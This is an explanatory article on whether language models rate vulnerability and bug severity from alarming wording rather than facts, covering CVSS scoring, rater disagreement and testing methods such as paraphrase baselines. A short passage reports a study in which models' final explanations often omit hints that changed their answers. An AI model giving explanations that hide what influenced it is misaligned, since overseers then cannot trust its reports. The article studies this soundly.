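# Do language models assign severity and impact labels from surface proxies?

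## What a severity label claims and how it is computed

A severity label is a category or number that indicates how bad the consequences of a problem are or could be. Software companies label security flaws, ordinary bugs and service outages this way, usually on a scale of Low, Medium, High and Critical. People have traditionally chosen the label, but security teams are now considering language models for the job. The model often receives only a written description of the problem. It may infer the consequences from the facts in that description, or it may respond to surface proxies. These are features of the text, such as an alarming word, a familiar type of flaw or length, that tend to accompany serious problems but do not make them serious.

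A flaw in curl, a widely used data transfer program, has been described in very different ways. Curl lets users set how long it waits before retrying a failed transfer. If a user sets a wait of weeks or longer, the number overflows the space that holds it, and curl may retry much sooner. Curl's *Bogus report filed by anonymous* (2023) records that an anonymous person entered this in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, as an "integer overflow vulnerability" that occurs "via crafted value". The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) rated it 9.8 out of 10, Critical. Curl's maintainer objected in *CVE-2020-19909 is everything that is wrong with CVEs* (2023) that it was not critical. OpenCVE's *CVE-2020-19909* reproduces a later description, which replaces "crafted value" with "a large value". It adds that many parties see no direct security impact on the user, and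 that early retries might in theory overload other systems.

A first note to this effect appeared in the record on 28 August 2023. Eight days later, according to the change log in *CVE-2020-19909*, the NVD replaced its assessment with one that works out to 3.3, Low. The flaw had not changed, but the raters, who were people, had more than new wording to go on. The note stated a consequence that the original report had left out, and the record linked to the maintainer's protest. The case therefore cannot separate the effect of alarming words from the effect of missing facts. Doing so requires a test that changes the wording but keeps the facts the same.

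### What people decide with a label

Both scores come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). FIRST, a US non-profit that supports computer security incident response teams, owns and maintains the system. According to FIRST's *User Guide* (2019), merchants that process credit cards must show that none of their systems has a vulnerability with a score of 4.0 or more. A merchant whose only vulnerability was the curl flaw could have failed that check in August and passed it in September.

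Security teams also use scores to decide what to fix first. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) surveyed 196 people who score vulnerabilities at work, and 59% of them used CVSS this way. Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) point out in *Narratives Mislead* that rewards on bug bounty platforms, where companies pay outsiders for finding flaws, typically grow with severity. The person who writes the report therefore has a reason to make the flaw sound severe. For service outages, the label often determines whether the alarm wakes an engineer at night.

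Severity is how bad the consequences would be if the bad thing happened. Likelihood is the probability that it happens, and urgency is how soon somebody has to act, which depends partly on whether a fix exists. Realised harm is the damage that has occurred, so a Critical flaw that nobody ever exploits causes none. CVSS separates these, at least in principle. Its base score describes properties of the flaw that stay constant over time and across installations. Separate "temporal" metrics adjust for working attack code and available fixes, and "environmental" metrics adjust for a particular organisation's systems. Publishers usually give only the base score. To produce it, scorers assume what FIRST calls "the reasonable worst case impact across different deployed environments" and an attacker who has already found the flaw. The score is therefore a judgement about what could happen under those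 assumptions, not a measurement of damage.

CVSS does not fully separate severity from likelihood. Half of the base score's arithmetic concerns how easy the attack is, and FIRST justifies higher scores for attacks over a network on the grounds that more people could attempt them, which is a consideration of likelihood. Even so, the score predicts attacks poorly. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compared CVSS with other systems for ranking vulnerabilities, including EPSS, which estimates the probability of exploitation. With both scales divided into ten bins, Cohen's kappa between them was 0.00, meaning no agreement beyond chance, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. This is not evidence of error in either scale, since they measure different things, but it does mean that we cannot check a severity label by looking at whether attackers later used the flaw.

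### The eight judgements behind a CVSS score

A scorer using CVSS version 3.1, which FIRST released in June 2019, makes eight separate judgements, and a fixed formula turns them into the base score. The CVSS vector records these judgements as a string. Each value except those for Scope carries a weight.

| Judgement | What the scorer decides | Values and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | How remote the attacker can be | Network 0.85; Adjacent 0.62; Local 0.55; Physical 0.2 |
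| Attack Complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions beyond the attacker's control | Low 0.77; High 0.44 |
| Privileges Required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85; Low 0.62, or 0.68 if Scope is Changed; High 0.27, or 0.5 if Scope is Changed |
| User Interaction (UI) | Whether another person has to do something | None 0.85; Required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Whether the attack affects resources under a different security authority | Unchanged; Changed (selects the equation) |
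| Confidentiality (C) | How much information the attacker obtains | High 0.56; Low 0.22; None 0 |
| Integrity (I) | How far the attacker can alter data | High 0.56; Low 0.22; None 0 |
| Availability (A) | How far the affected component stops working | High 0.56; Low 0.22; None 0 |

The last three are the impact metrics, which describe the direct consequence of a successful attack. Several of their terms have narrower meanings than in ordinary speech. High confidentiality impact means the attacker obtains everything in the affected component, or obtains less but with a direct and serious effect, as with an administrator's password. The value is Low if some restricted information leaks but the attacker cannot choose which, and no serious loss follows directly. Availability refers to whether the service runs, not to its data, so an attacker who deletes all of a website's files damages only integrity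 if the web server still answers requests.

Scope is harder to judge. It changes when a flaw in something governed by one security authority affects resources governed by another. A security authority is a mechanism that controls who may use which resources, such as an operating system or a sandbox. A flaw that lets a program escape from a virtual machine and read files on the host changes Scope, because the host has its own authority. A flaw in a simple PDF reader that compromises other files on the same computer leaves Scope unchanged however many files it reaches, because the extent of the damage is scored under impact.

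Scorers should count only a final outcome they are confident the attacker can achieve. FIRST illustrates this with two flaws that disclose the administrator's password in plain text, so the summary "leaks the administrator's password" would fit both. In one, an unauthenticated remote attacker obtains the password from a web server. The scorer does not know whether the attacker can use it anywhere, so only confidentiality is High and the score is 7.5. In the other, a user who can already log in to the machine obtains the password and can log in again as administrator. All three impacts are High, and the score is 7.8 even though the attack has to start locally.

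### From the vector to the score

The formula first combines the three impact weights into an impact sub-score (ISS), and the four weights for ease of attack into an exploitability score:

ISS = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

If Scope is Unchanged:

Impact = 6.42 × ISS

Base score = Impact + Exploitability, with a maximum of 10

If Scope is Changed:

Impact = 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)¹⁵

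Base score = 1.08 × (Impact + Exploitability), with a maximum of 10

If Impact is zero or less, the base score is 0, however easy the attack. Otherwise, the last step rounds the result up to one decimal place, so 4.02 becomes 4.1 and 4.00 stays 4.0 (NVD, *CVSS v3.1 Equations*). A score of 0.0 is None, 0.1 to 3.9 is Low, 4.0 to 6.9 is Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 is High and 9.0 to 10.0 is Critical. Older records may use CVSS 2.0, which had no Critical band and rated all scores from 7.0 to 10.0 as High (NVD, *Vulnerability Metrics*).

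A flaw in a web application might let any logged-in user see and alter some of other users' records, without control over which ones. The attack works over the network, needs no special conditions, and requires only an ordinary account, with no help from a victim. Its effects stay within one security authority. The vector is AV:N/AC:L/PR:L/UI:N/S:U/C:L/I:L/A:N.

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 2.835

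ISS = 1 − (0.78 × 0.78 × 1) = 0.3916

Impact = 6.42 × 0.3916 = 2.514

The sum is 5.349, which rounds up to 5.4, a Medium rating. A second scorer might read "can access and modify customer records" as total control over the data and set confidentiality and integrity to High. Exploitability would stay at 2.835.

ISS = 1 − (0.44 × 0.44 × 1) = 0.8064

Impact = 6.42 × 0.8064 = 5.177

The sum is 8.012, which rounds up to 8.1, or High. Misreading two words has moved the flaw up a band. Misreading one would have been enough, as the intermediate row below shows, and misreading a third, on Scope, would raise the flaw to Critical.

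| Reading of the same flaw | Exploitability | Impact | Base score | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C:L, I:L, Scope Unchanged | 2.835 | 2.514 | 5.4 | Medium |
| C:H, I:L, Scope Unchanged | 2.835 | 4.217 | 7.1 | High |
| C:H, I:H, Scope Unchanged | 2.835 | 5.177 | 8.1 | High |
| C:H, I:H, Scope Changed | 3.110 | 5.758 | 9.6 | Critical |

The first High adds 1.7 points and the second adds 1.0, because the formula multiplies the fractions that remain intact instead of adding up the losses. In the curl case, the NVD revised five of the eight judgements. It first treated the flaw as a network attack by a stranger with total loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, then as a local attack by an existing user with a Low effect on availability and none on confidentiality or integrity.

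Reporting scores to one decimal place suggests more precision than the method has. According to FIRST, its working group assigned metric values to real vulnerabilities, sorted them into severity groups by judgement, and then had the consultancy Deloitte & Touche help adjust the formula's parameters until it roughly reproduced the sorting. The group accepted deviations of up to half a point, so a combination that the experts regarded as High may score from 6.6 to 9.3. The scores reflect an ordering that experts agreed on, so an 8.1 does not mean one and a half times the damage of a 5.4.

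### How consistently people apply it

Most research on automated scoring takes its reference labels from CVE entries or from the NVD. The CVE Program gives each publicly known vulnerability an identifier and a short description. By mid-2025 it had authorised 458 organisations in 40 countries, from software vendors to bounty platforms, to write entries (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026, *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*). These CVE Numbering Authorities may add their own CVSS vector. NIST, the US standards agency, runs the NVD, which lists the entries and adds details such as severity scores and affected products. Since April 2026, NIST no longer routinely scores entries that arrive with a score (NIST, 2026).

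Wunder and colleagues tested how well people who assign CVSS scores agree with each other. They asked first three and then 18 experienced scorers where disputes tend to arise, and chose eight real security issues of those kinds. In the winter of 2020/21, 196 participants, who had used CVSS for 6.5 years on average, each scored four of these issues from short descriptions. The researchers focused on the Attack Vector, User Interaction and Scope metrics, and took the correct answers from FIRST's published examples.

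Participants disagreed about stored cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants a script in a web page and the script runs when other people open the page. FIRST's examples count opening the page as user interaction, and 58% of participants agreed. On Scope, about 60% chose Unchanged and 40% chose Changed for each of five quite different flaws. One participant wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." Such disagreements can change the severity label. For a flaw in Adobe Acrobat, the official answers of Local for Attack Vector and Unchanged for Scope give a score of 7.8, which is High. About 40% of participants chose Network instead of Local, and about as many chose Changed instead of Unchanged. Choosing both gives 9.6, which is Critical.

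Some participants decided on a score first and then chose metric values to produce it. One set the attack vector to Physical for a minor weakness purely to bring the score down to Low. Years of experience made no difference to accuracy, but participants who consulted the official documents while scoring were more accurate. About 30% of participants had never read those documents.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants rescored two of their four original issues and scored two new ones. The study's best-known figure, 68%, is the share of these participants who changed the severity of at least one repeated issue. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) changed severity band, 27 up and 24 down. The share that changed ranged from 11 of 32 for a server that reveals its software version to 15 of 27 for a missing security setting on a cookie. Everyday scoring is probably more consistent, because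 the researchers had picked issues that divided people in the first round or that barely count as vulnerabilities, and because scorers at work know more about the product and often have colleagues check the result.

Published scores also vary. Zhang and colleagues compared 44,180 entries that carried both a numbering authority's vector and the NVD's. For 194 of 266 authorities, the typical entry differed from the NVD's version in at least one judgement. They also grouped entries that one organisation had described in identical words. At Microsoft, 207 of 291 such groups contained conflicting vectors. Some of those entries concerned different products or types of weakness, but 75 of the 159 groups whose entries matched on both still had conflicting vectors. No person or machine could recover all of those labels from the descriptions alone.

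Interviews with the NVD and six numbering authorities revealed reasons besides carelessness for scores to differ. Vendors know things about their products that the NVD does not, and NVD analysts may assume the worst case when a description is thin. A Linux distributor may rightly score a flaw lower because its default settings block part of the attack. Sources that agree can also be wrong. For a flaw in the container software runC, two analysts who had carried out the attack found that it needs administrator rights inside the container, so the value for "Privileges Required" should be "High". The NVD, Red Hat and Canonical had all published "None", and SUSE had published "Low".

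After January 2025, the share of authorities whose typical entry differs from the NVD's fell from 48% to 16%, on a looser count that treats a missing NVD score as agreement. NIST has had a backlog since early 2024, so some of that agreement may only reflect missing scores. Longer descriptions became more common in the same period, which would also reduce disagreement.

People seem to rate severity more consistently when they have a clear rubric and some practice. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a payment protocol for AI agents, eight raters worked through two calibration examples, then filled in CVSS 4.0 metrics and ten further factors for each threat. A formula converted these answers into a severity band, which matched the original rater's band in 111 of 120 ratings. That rate isn't corrected for chance, and raters can reach the same band while disagreeing on the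 underlying judgements, but it is far above what Wunder and colleagues found with harder cases and no shared training.

*From Description to Score* (Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) cites the 68% figure as a reason to automate scoring. The figure also makes human scores a less reliable reference for judging automated ones. Where a model's label differs from the reference, the model may have misread the text, the human may have erred, or the text may have left the matter open. A match doesn't prove that the model judged soundly either, since the human may have followed the wording. Feng and colleagues describe a report about a website that lets users change their e-mail address without entering a password. The bounty platform Huntr published a score of 8.1 and the NVD published 3.5. Huntr's score counts an account takeover that the reporter never claimed, so a model that made the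 same assumption would be marked correct against that score.

A model trained on one source may also learn that source's labelling habits. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt an earlier classifier that predicts CVSS judgements from descriptions and tested it against the labels of individual authorities. On entries from Wordfence, a security company, its accuracy on the User Interaction metric was about 40% lower than the published figure. Bug trackers, which have no formula for severity levels, also supply noisy labels.

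The direction of a model's errors is more informative than a single accuracy figure. The repeat ratings in Wunder's study moved up almost as often as down, so one person's inconsistency would not by itself make a model look too severe, but differences between sources could. Where vendors disagree with the NVD, they tend to score about 1.2 points higher, while independent researchers tend to score about 1.1 points lower. The same model's scores may therefore look too high against one set of labels and too low against another. An upward shift that persists across several sources is much harder to attribute to the labels.

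## How to tell whether a label follows wording or consequences

A test for reliance on wording has to distinguish surface proxies from shortcuts. A proxy is a feature of the text that correlates with the correct label, such as the word "overflow" in the curl entry. A shortcut is a learned rule that relies on a proxy, so it works on the usual data but fails when that correlation breaks. Reports can contain many proxies without a given model relying on any of them.

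*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects many failures of this kind that researchers had previously described under separate names. In one, a classifier detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token in the scan. Some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others, so the classifier could guess reasonably well from the hospital alone.

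The token was real evidence. It was worth using if nothing else was known about a patient, and the rule would have scored well on further scans from the same hospitals. But the token had no bearing on whether a particular patient was ill. The word "overflow" is similar. Many overflows let an attacker run code, so a high guess is sensible when the word is all a rater has. In curl, though, the overflow made a program retry too soon. Testing a model on more reports of the usual kind would not reveal that it relies on the word, because the word would correlate with severity in those reports too.

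### Correlations, error patterns and word counts

The easiest evidence to gather is a correlation between a model's labels and some feature of the text, such as longer reports getting higher labels. Length may have caused the higher labels, but a serious flaw may also take more steps to explain, or people may write more carefully about flaws that worry them. Comparing only reports with the same human label removes part of this problem, as does checking whether the model's labels rise more steeply with length than the human ones. Neither check is conclusive, because the human labels contain errors and people may also be swayed by length. A correlation can suggest which features to test, but it can't show that shortening a report would lower its label.

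Errors that mostly go in one direction are even weaker evidence that a label follows wording. Feng and colleagues gave eight models a set of bug bounty reports that included 25 of Low severity, and no model recognised more than one of the 25. Alarming language could explain that, but so could missing context, because a model that assumes the worst about whatever a report leaves out will score too high regardless of alarming words. The direction of the errors can also depend on how the researcher lays out the answer options. *Safety-Flag* (2026) reports that Gemma-2-9B, when deciding whether to flag items from an ethics benchmark, wrongly flagged 26% of harmless items and missed 6% of harmful ones. When the researchers swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", those rates became 4% and 46% on the same content.

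Researchers also compare language models with a TF-IDF baseline, a simple classifier that uses only counts of words and short phrases, giving less weight to those that are common everywhere. It learns from labelled examples which words go with which severity, but it cannot reason about what an attacker would gain. If it scores well, then a high score on that benchmark doesn't require such reasoning. On short vulnerability descriptions, these classifiers do beat some language models. This is mainly a finding about the benchmark, and it doesn't show how a language model reaches its own labels. It also doesn't show that the words are uninformative, since a word like "unauthenticated" almost directly states one of the eight CVSS judgements.

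*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) shows that a cue can reveal the right answer without a model making full use of it, though the task was finding errors rather than rating severity. Xu and Gao gave models 30-step logs of an AI agent's work, each with one error planted by the benchmark's makers, and asked which step was wrong. A TF-IDF classifier that read each step on its own picked the right one in all 311 logs, while GPT-4.1 did so in 58.8%. The logs contained a second cue, because planting the error had left the later steps without recorded reasoning. A rule that always picked the last step with reasoning was right in 310 of the 311 logs.

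Xu and Gao then filled the empty steps with plausible reasoning, which moved the second giveaway to the end of the log and left the error where it was. GPT-4.1 lost 4.2 points of accuracy and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9.0. Before the change, the two models had together given 361 correct answers at the step where the reasoning stopped. None of these answers moved to the new stopping point, so the models were not following this giveaway, even though it was a strong one. By contrast, small models that the researchers had fine-tuned on the benchmark's own labels scored almost 100% on the original logs and lost between 31 and 99 points when the giveaway moved. Few of their answers moved to the new stopping point (at most 8.4%), but their accuracy had depended on the old one.

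For severity labels, a model fine-tuned on past labels may be at greater risk of following wording than one working zero-shot from instructions alone, though this is an inference from a different task. A simple classifier's poor result doesn't rule out surface cues. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) describes datasets in which a classifier that sees only part of the input does badly, although the full input contains trivial patterns that a model could exploit.

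### Changing the wording, changing the facts

Xu and Gao learned more from editing the logs than from scoring the models on them. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) describes two general tests of this kind, adapted from software testing. An invariance test changes the input in a way that should not change the answer. A directional expectation test changes the input in a way that should move the answer in a known direction. For severity labels, where the edit changes a fact that matters, a plainer name for the second test is a sensitivity test. Both tests can be run without knowing the correct label, as long as we know how the labels before and after the edit should relate. This is especially useful for severity, because experienced scorers often disagree about the correct label.

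The invented web application flaw from the CVSS calculation above can be used for both. The table shows four versions of a report on the flaw, each with the score that its stated facts support.

| Version | Text | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Any logged-in user can see and alter some of other users' records, but cannot choose which. | 5.4, Medium |
| Neutral paraphrase | Everyone with an account is able to view and change some records belonging to others, without control over which. | 5.4, Medium |
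| Alarming wording | A devastating flaw! Any logged-in user can see and alter some of other users' records, but cannot choose which. | 5.4, Medium |
| Changed fact | Any logged-in administrator can see and alter some of other users' records, but cannot choose which. | 3.8, Low |

The last version replaces one word, which raises Privileges Required from Low to High. This cuts the exploitability score from 2.835 to 1.235 and lowers the total to 3.749, which rounds up to 3.8.

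A model fails an invariance test if it labels the original Medium and the alarming version High. One failure may be an accident, but a consistent pattern would be direct evidence that wording affects the labels. A pass is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the test covers only the words the researcher tried, and a model that answers "High" to everything always passes. The edit must also leave the facts unchanged, and even a small change in wording can alter them. Replacing "crafted value" with "a large value" in the curl entry, for example, removes the implication that an attacker chose the value on purpose.

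The sensitivity test detects a model that always answers "High". Geirhos and colleagues warn of excessive invariance, where a model ignores features that people would rely on. In the example, the label ought to fall when "user" becomes "administrator". This edit is a demanding test because "administrator" may itself sound serious, so a model that follows the wording might raise the label instead. Geirhos and colleagues recommend tests in which two cues conflict in this way, such as pictures in which an object's shape conflicts with its surface texture.

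However, an unchanged label is not always a failure. If "any logged-in user" became "anyone on the internet", the score would rise from 5.4 to 6.5, but the correct label would still be Medium. Researchers can check whether the model accounted for the change by asking for the vector or the score as well as the label. A model can also pass the sensitivity test and still react to alarming words, because its label can depend on both the facts and the wording.

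*Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) used a sensitivity test to check whether natural language inference models ignore the first of the two sentences they are given. The task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Earlier work had found that a simple classifier could often guess the answer from the second sentence alone, because the people who wrote those sentences had left patterns in them. Many researchers concluded that models trained on such data ignore the first sentence.

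Srikanth and Rudinger picked examples that a restricted classifier got right, then rewrote the first sentence so that the right answer changed. In one example, the first sentence has a girl walking an ox through a green field, which contradicts the second sentence, where she rides it in a desert. The edited first sentence has her riding the ox through the Sahara, so the second sentence now follows. They made 600 such edits, covering eight kinds of change in the answer. A RoBERTa model that saw both sentences gave the new answer 75% to 90% of the time for seven of the eight kinds, but only 42% of the time when the answer changed from "neither" to "follows". A word-count model scored 16% and 24.3% on the two halves of the set, partly because the researchers had chosen examples it was likely to get wrong.

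One paper calls simple classifiers "agnostic warning signs" because they show that a model could be ignoring the context, but not that it is. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covers more tasks and datasets, and its results are less favourable to the models. It finds that some models do rely on the patterns these classifiers pick up, depending on the task and the data. A result for one kind of severity report may therefore not carry over to another.

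### Why an edited report needs a comparison

A label may also change only because the prompt is worded differently. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) used a Gemini model to label work tasks by their exposure to automation, then reworded the instructions three times without changing the categories or thresholds. Between 11% and 16% of 1,000 tasks switched between "exposed" and "not exposed", but 96% to 98% stayed within one level of their original label. Severity labels are prone to the same kind of change because many reports lie close to a boundary between levels.

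Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that changes in a model's answers caused by rewording alone undermine many experiments with edited prompts. An edit that changes a patient's gender also changes the wording, and either could change the answer. They propose using a paraphrase as a baseline. The researcher measures what share of the tokens (words or pieces of words) the edit changes, then has another model paraphrase the original prompt, keeping its meaning and changing about the same share of tokens. The edit counts as having an effect of its own only if it changes the answers more than the paraphrase does.

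One study compared the effects of swapping the patient's gender and paraphrasing the question on 919 medical exam questions in which gender should not matter. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the gender swap changed 14.9% of answers and paraphrasing changed 14.1%. That difference is well within chance, so the 14.9% is not evidence of gender bias by itself. A model with 70 billion parameters changed fewer answers, 7.4% after the gender swap and 6.0% after paraphrasing. This difference was small but statistically detectable.

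When the researchers increased the share of tokens that a neutral paraphrase changed from 5% to 60%, the share of answers that flipped on one question rose from 6% to 14%. Comparing an edit with a paraphrase that changes much more of the text will therefore make the edit look less harmful than it is, and a paraphrase that changes much less will have the opposite effect.

Yang and colleagues then returned to an earlier study of medical triage, which had found models sensitive to patients' gender and style of writing. It used 100 patient descriptions and three yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient could manage at home. The edits swapped or removed gender, added uncertainty, or added "colorful" language (exclamations and words like "really" and "very"). With two Llama models and five ways of measuring change, there were 120 comparisons with the paraphrase baseline. Only five were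 statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and all five involved colorful language and the smaller model. Colorful language flipped that model's answers about managing at home 17 percentage points more often than paraphrase did.

The exception is relevant because, of the four edits, colorful language is the closest to alarming wording in a bug report. Its effect may be slightly inflated, because some colorful versions changed so much of the text that no paraphrase could match them. With only 100 descriptions, the test could miss small effects, so the other results do not prove that the models ignore gender or uncertainty. Paraphrases can also shift the meaning by accident, which makes it harder for an edit to show an effect larger than the baseline.

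Running the same prompt several times is not an adequate substitute for a paraphrase, because it measures how much the answers vary by chance but not how sensitive they are to rewording. Yang and colleagues tested 24 combinations of edit, question and model. In 14 of them, the answers changed more after the edit than they did across repeated runs, but 12 of those 14 showed no significant effect against the paraphrase baseline.

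*Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also included a paraphrase baseline. It tested how three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters chose in moral dilemmas, medical triage, court cases and conflicts between personal obligations. Making an option more vivid, for instance by changing "censor the post" to "hit censor, stopping it from spreading", flipped 9% to 17% of decisions, compared with 11% to 19% for plain paraphrase. Retelling the scenario in terms of different values flipped 36% to 47%, compared with 18% to 22% for paraphrase.

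I would not read the larger figure as pure sensitivity to wording.

 One retelling turns "a post with harmful ideology" into "a contested idea raising an open debate", which removes the harm along with the tone.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a researcher has a model label 200 vulnerability reports in three versions: as written, reworded to sound alarming with the same facts, and neutrally paraphrased with about as many words changed. The alarming wording changes 36 labels (18%), and the neutral paraphrase changes 28 (14%).

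Alarming rewording changed 18% of the labels, but rewording of any kind changes about 14%. The excess is 4 percentage points, or 8 reports in 200. This is a net figure, so it does not identify eight particular reports that would have kept their labels without the alarming words.

The excess also ignores direction. The changes might break down like this:

| Rewording | Labels raised | Labels lowered | Total changed | Net rise |
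|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 31 | 5 | 36 | 26 |
| Neutral | 14 | 14 | 28 | 0 |

Here the neutral paraphrase changes labels without making them more severe overall, while the alarming wording raises 26 more labels than it lowers, or 13% of all reports. The 4-point excess understates this effect because it counts changes in either direction. If the alarming wording had raised 18 labels and lowered 18, the excess would still be 4 points, but the wording would have made the labels less stable without making them more severe overall. The starting labels also matter, because a report already labeled Critical cannot go up.

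Yang and colleagues asked a model whether short biographies described a professor or a nurse, then swapped the person's gender. The swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. But changing a man to a woman consistently lowered the model's log-odds of "professor", a measure of its preference for that answer, by about half a unit. This shift was rarely large enough to change the answer, so counting changed answers barely revealed it.

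Whether the 4-point excess could be chance depends on how many reports changed under only one of the two rewordings, which can't be worked out from the totals. Suppose 20 reports changed under both rewordings, 16 under only the alarming one and 8 under only the neutral one. Only the 24 reports that changed under a single rewording help compare the two. If both rewordings were equally disruptive, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 8 would occur about 15% of the time, so the evidence is weak. If instead 27 reports changed under both, 9 under only the alarming wording and 1 under only the neutral wording, the totals would still be 36 and 28, but a split at least as uneven as 9 to 1 would occur only about 2% of the time.

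A paired test therefore needs all three labels for every report, from the same model with the same settings. Running each version several times would help separate the effect of the wording from chance variation. To test whether alarming wording raises the label, the researcher can subtract each report's neutral-wording label from its alarming-wording label, measure the difference in bands, and check whether the average is above zero.

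### Asking the model for its reasons

Asking a model why it chose a label is easier than testing it on edited text, and the answer can suggest what the model relied on. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) examines the reasoning that models wrote while rating the severity of distress in online posts. The reasoning often focused on phrases such as "existential crisis" and "lost all hope", and gave less weight to whether the post described any concrete impairment. In one case, the model treated "I lost all hope" as meeting a formal criterion for at least moderate severity. This looks like reliance on a surface proxy, but only removing the phrase and having the model rate the post again could show whether the phrase affected the rating.

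Models' explanations often leave out what influenced their answers. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions and added hints towards particular answers, such as a user's stated opinion. When a hint changed an answer, the models' reasoning acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. A keyword search found acknowledgements in the models' working notes in about 87.5% of cases, but in their final answers in only about 28.6%. A security team that reads only the final explanation could therefore miss most of these influences. The exact rates are uncertain because Young found that three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 points apart.

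*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) takes a more favourable view of models' explanations. It defines an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict what the model will do with related inputs, and it finds that models' explanations do help. An explanation can help with such predictions and still leave out something that influenced the model's answer. For severity labels, an explanation can suggest which edit to try. If the explanation for a High label is that the attacker needs no account, a researcher can add an account requirement and see whether the label falls.

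## Severity scores from short vulnerability descriptions

The description of CVE-2024-0057 names three Microsoft products and includes the words "Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability". It does not state what an attacker could do or what access the attack would need. Researchers ask models for the eight CVSS judgements, the base score or the severity label based on texts like this. Most descriptions contain only a little more information. The median length was 271 characters among the 31,000 entries that Jafarikhah and colleagues collected. An NVD analyst can also open the vendor's advisory, which the model is not given.

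Those analysts now score far fewer entries. Since 15 April 2026, NIST has routinely added scores and other details only to priority entries. *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (Dixit, Dong and Li, 2026) reports that an entry qualifies if attackers have already exploited the flaw, the federal government uses the software, or the software counts as critical under an executive order. NIST still lists the rest, but as "lowest priority", and anyone who wants one scored has to ask. It changed its policy because submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the 2026 total had passed 100,000 by mid-November.

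The submitting organisation provides a score for some of these entries. For the others, a model can predict one from the description using little compute. Dixit, Dong and Li fine-tuned such a model in two and a half hours on a single Apple chip.

### Accuracy compared with a constant answer

Jafarikhah and colleagues gave the descriptions to six models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Llama 3.3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3. The prompt included two worked examples and asked for the eight judgements but not the score. The reference labels came from the CVE List, so they mostly reflect the views of the submitting organisations, not the NVD's. The researchers compared each model's accuracy with that of a baseline that always gave the most common value. GPT-5 performed best overall.

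| Judgement | GPT-5 accuracy | Always the most common value | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | 87.96% | 72.65% | 15.3 |
| Attack Complexity | 84.66% | 83.85% | 0.8 |
| Privileges Required | 71.61% | 49.51% | 22.1 |
| User Interaction | 88.95% | 63.26% | 25.7 |
| Scope | 76.68% | 67.84% | 8.8 |
| Confidentiality | 76.05% | 45.36% | 30.7 |
| Integrity | 78.10% | 37.30% | 40.8 |
| Availability | 67.95% | 39.65% | 28.3 |

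GPT-5's 84.66% accuracy on Attack Complexity is only slightly better than always answering "Low". The other five models did worse than that constant answer, because they were wrong more often than right when they didn't answer "Low". GPT-5's gains over a constant answer are much larger on the three impact judgements, so it does extract information about consequences from the text. These gains don't show whether it gets that information from particular words or from an understanding of the flaw.

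All six models misjudged Availability for the same 28.7% of entries. These entries account for about nine tenths of GPT-5's Availability errors. The paper also reports that all six misjudged Attack Complexity for 17.9% of entries, but this can't be right, since GPT-5 misjudged it for only 15.3%. Training classifiers to combine the six models' answers raised average accuracy only from 78.55% to 79.54%.

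Jafarikhah and colleagues attribute the shared errors mainly to descriptions that leave out important facts. That is plausible, but a misleading word in the description could also lead all six models to the same wrong answer, and an incorrect reference label could cause correct answers to be counted as errors.

Marchiori, Donadel and Conti (2025), in *Can LLMs Classify CVEs?*, tested seven mostly smaller models on 1,000 entries from March 2025 onwards. The best model got Attack Vector right 98% of the time, but none exceeded 48% on Privileges Required or 47% on Availability. Conventional classifiers reached 73% and 77% on these two after training on embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) of tens of thousands of labelled entries. The comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers tested the classifiers on a random fifth of entries from all years and the language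 models only on the newest.

Marchiori and colleagues suggest that language models may respond to "rhetorical cues not closely tied to CVSS definitions", but they did not test this. A simpler explanation is that the conventional classifiers were trained on entries labeled by people, while the language models were given at most three examples.

*AutoCVSS* (Sanvito, Arriciati and colleagues, 2025) supports the simpler explanation. With no examples, GPT-4o averaged 75.7% across the eight judgements. Adding FIRST's official definitions to the prompt barely changed the average (75.0%), but adding the 24 most similar past entries with their labels raised it to 91.5%. The best fine-tuned classifier reached 92.9%. The past labels evidently supplied information that the definitions did not, probably how the NVD applies those definitions in practice. Some of the gain may also come from copying, because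 near-identical descriptions recur in the CVE list and a random split can put one among the examples and another among the test entries.

### Recall, reasoning and length

A model can also get a score right by recalling it. Jafarikhah and colleagues added fields to the prompt for 1,000 entries from 2024. The affected product and the flaw type made little difference, but the CVE identifier greatly improved accuracy. The models were recalling published vectors, which requires no judgement about the flaw, so the researchers left identifiers out of their main experiment.

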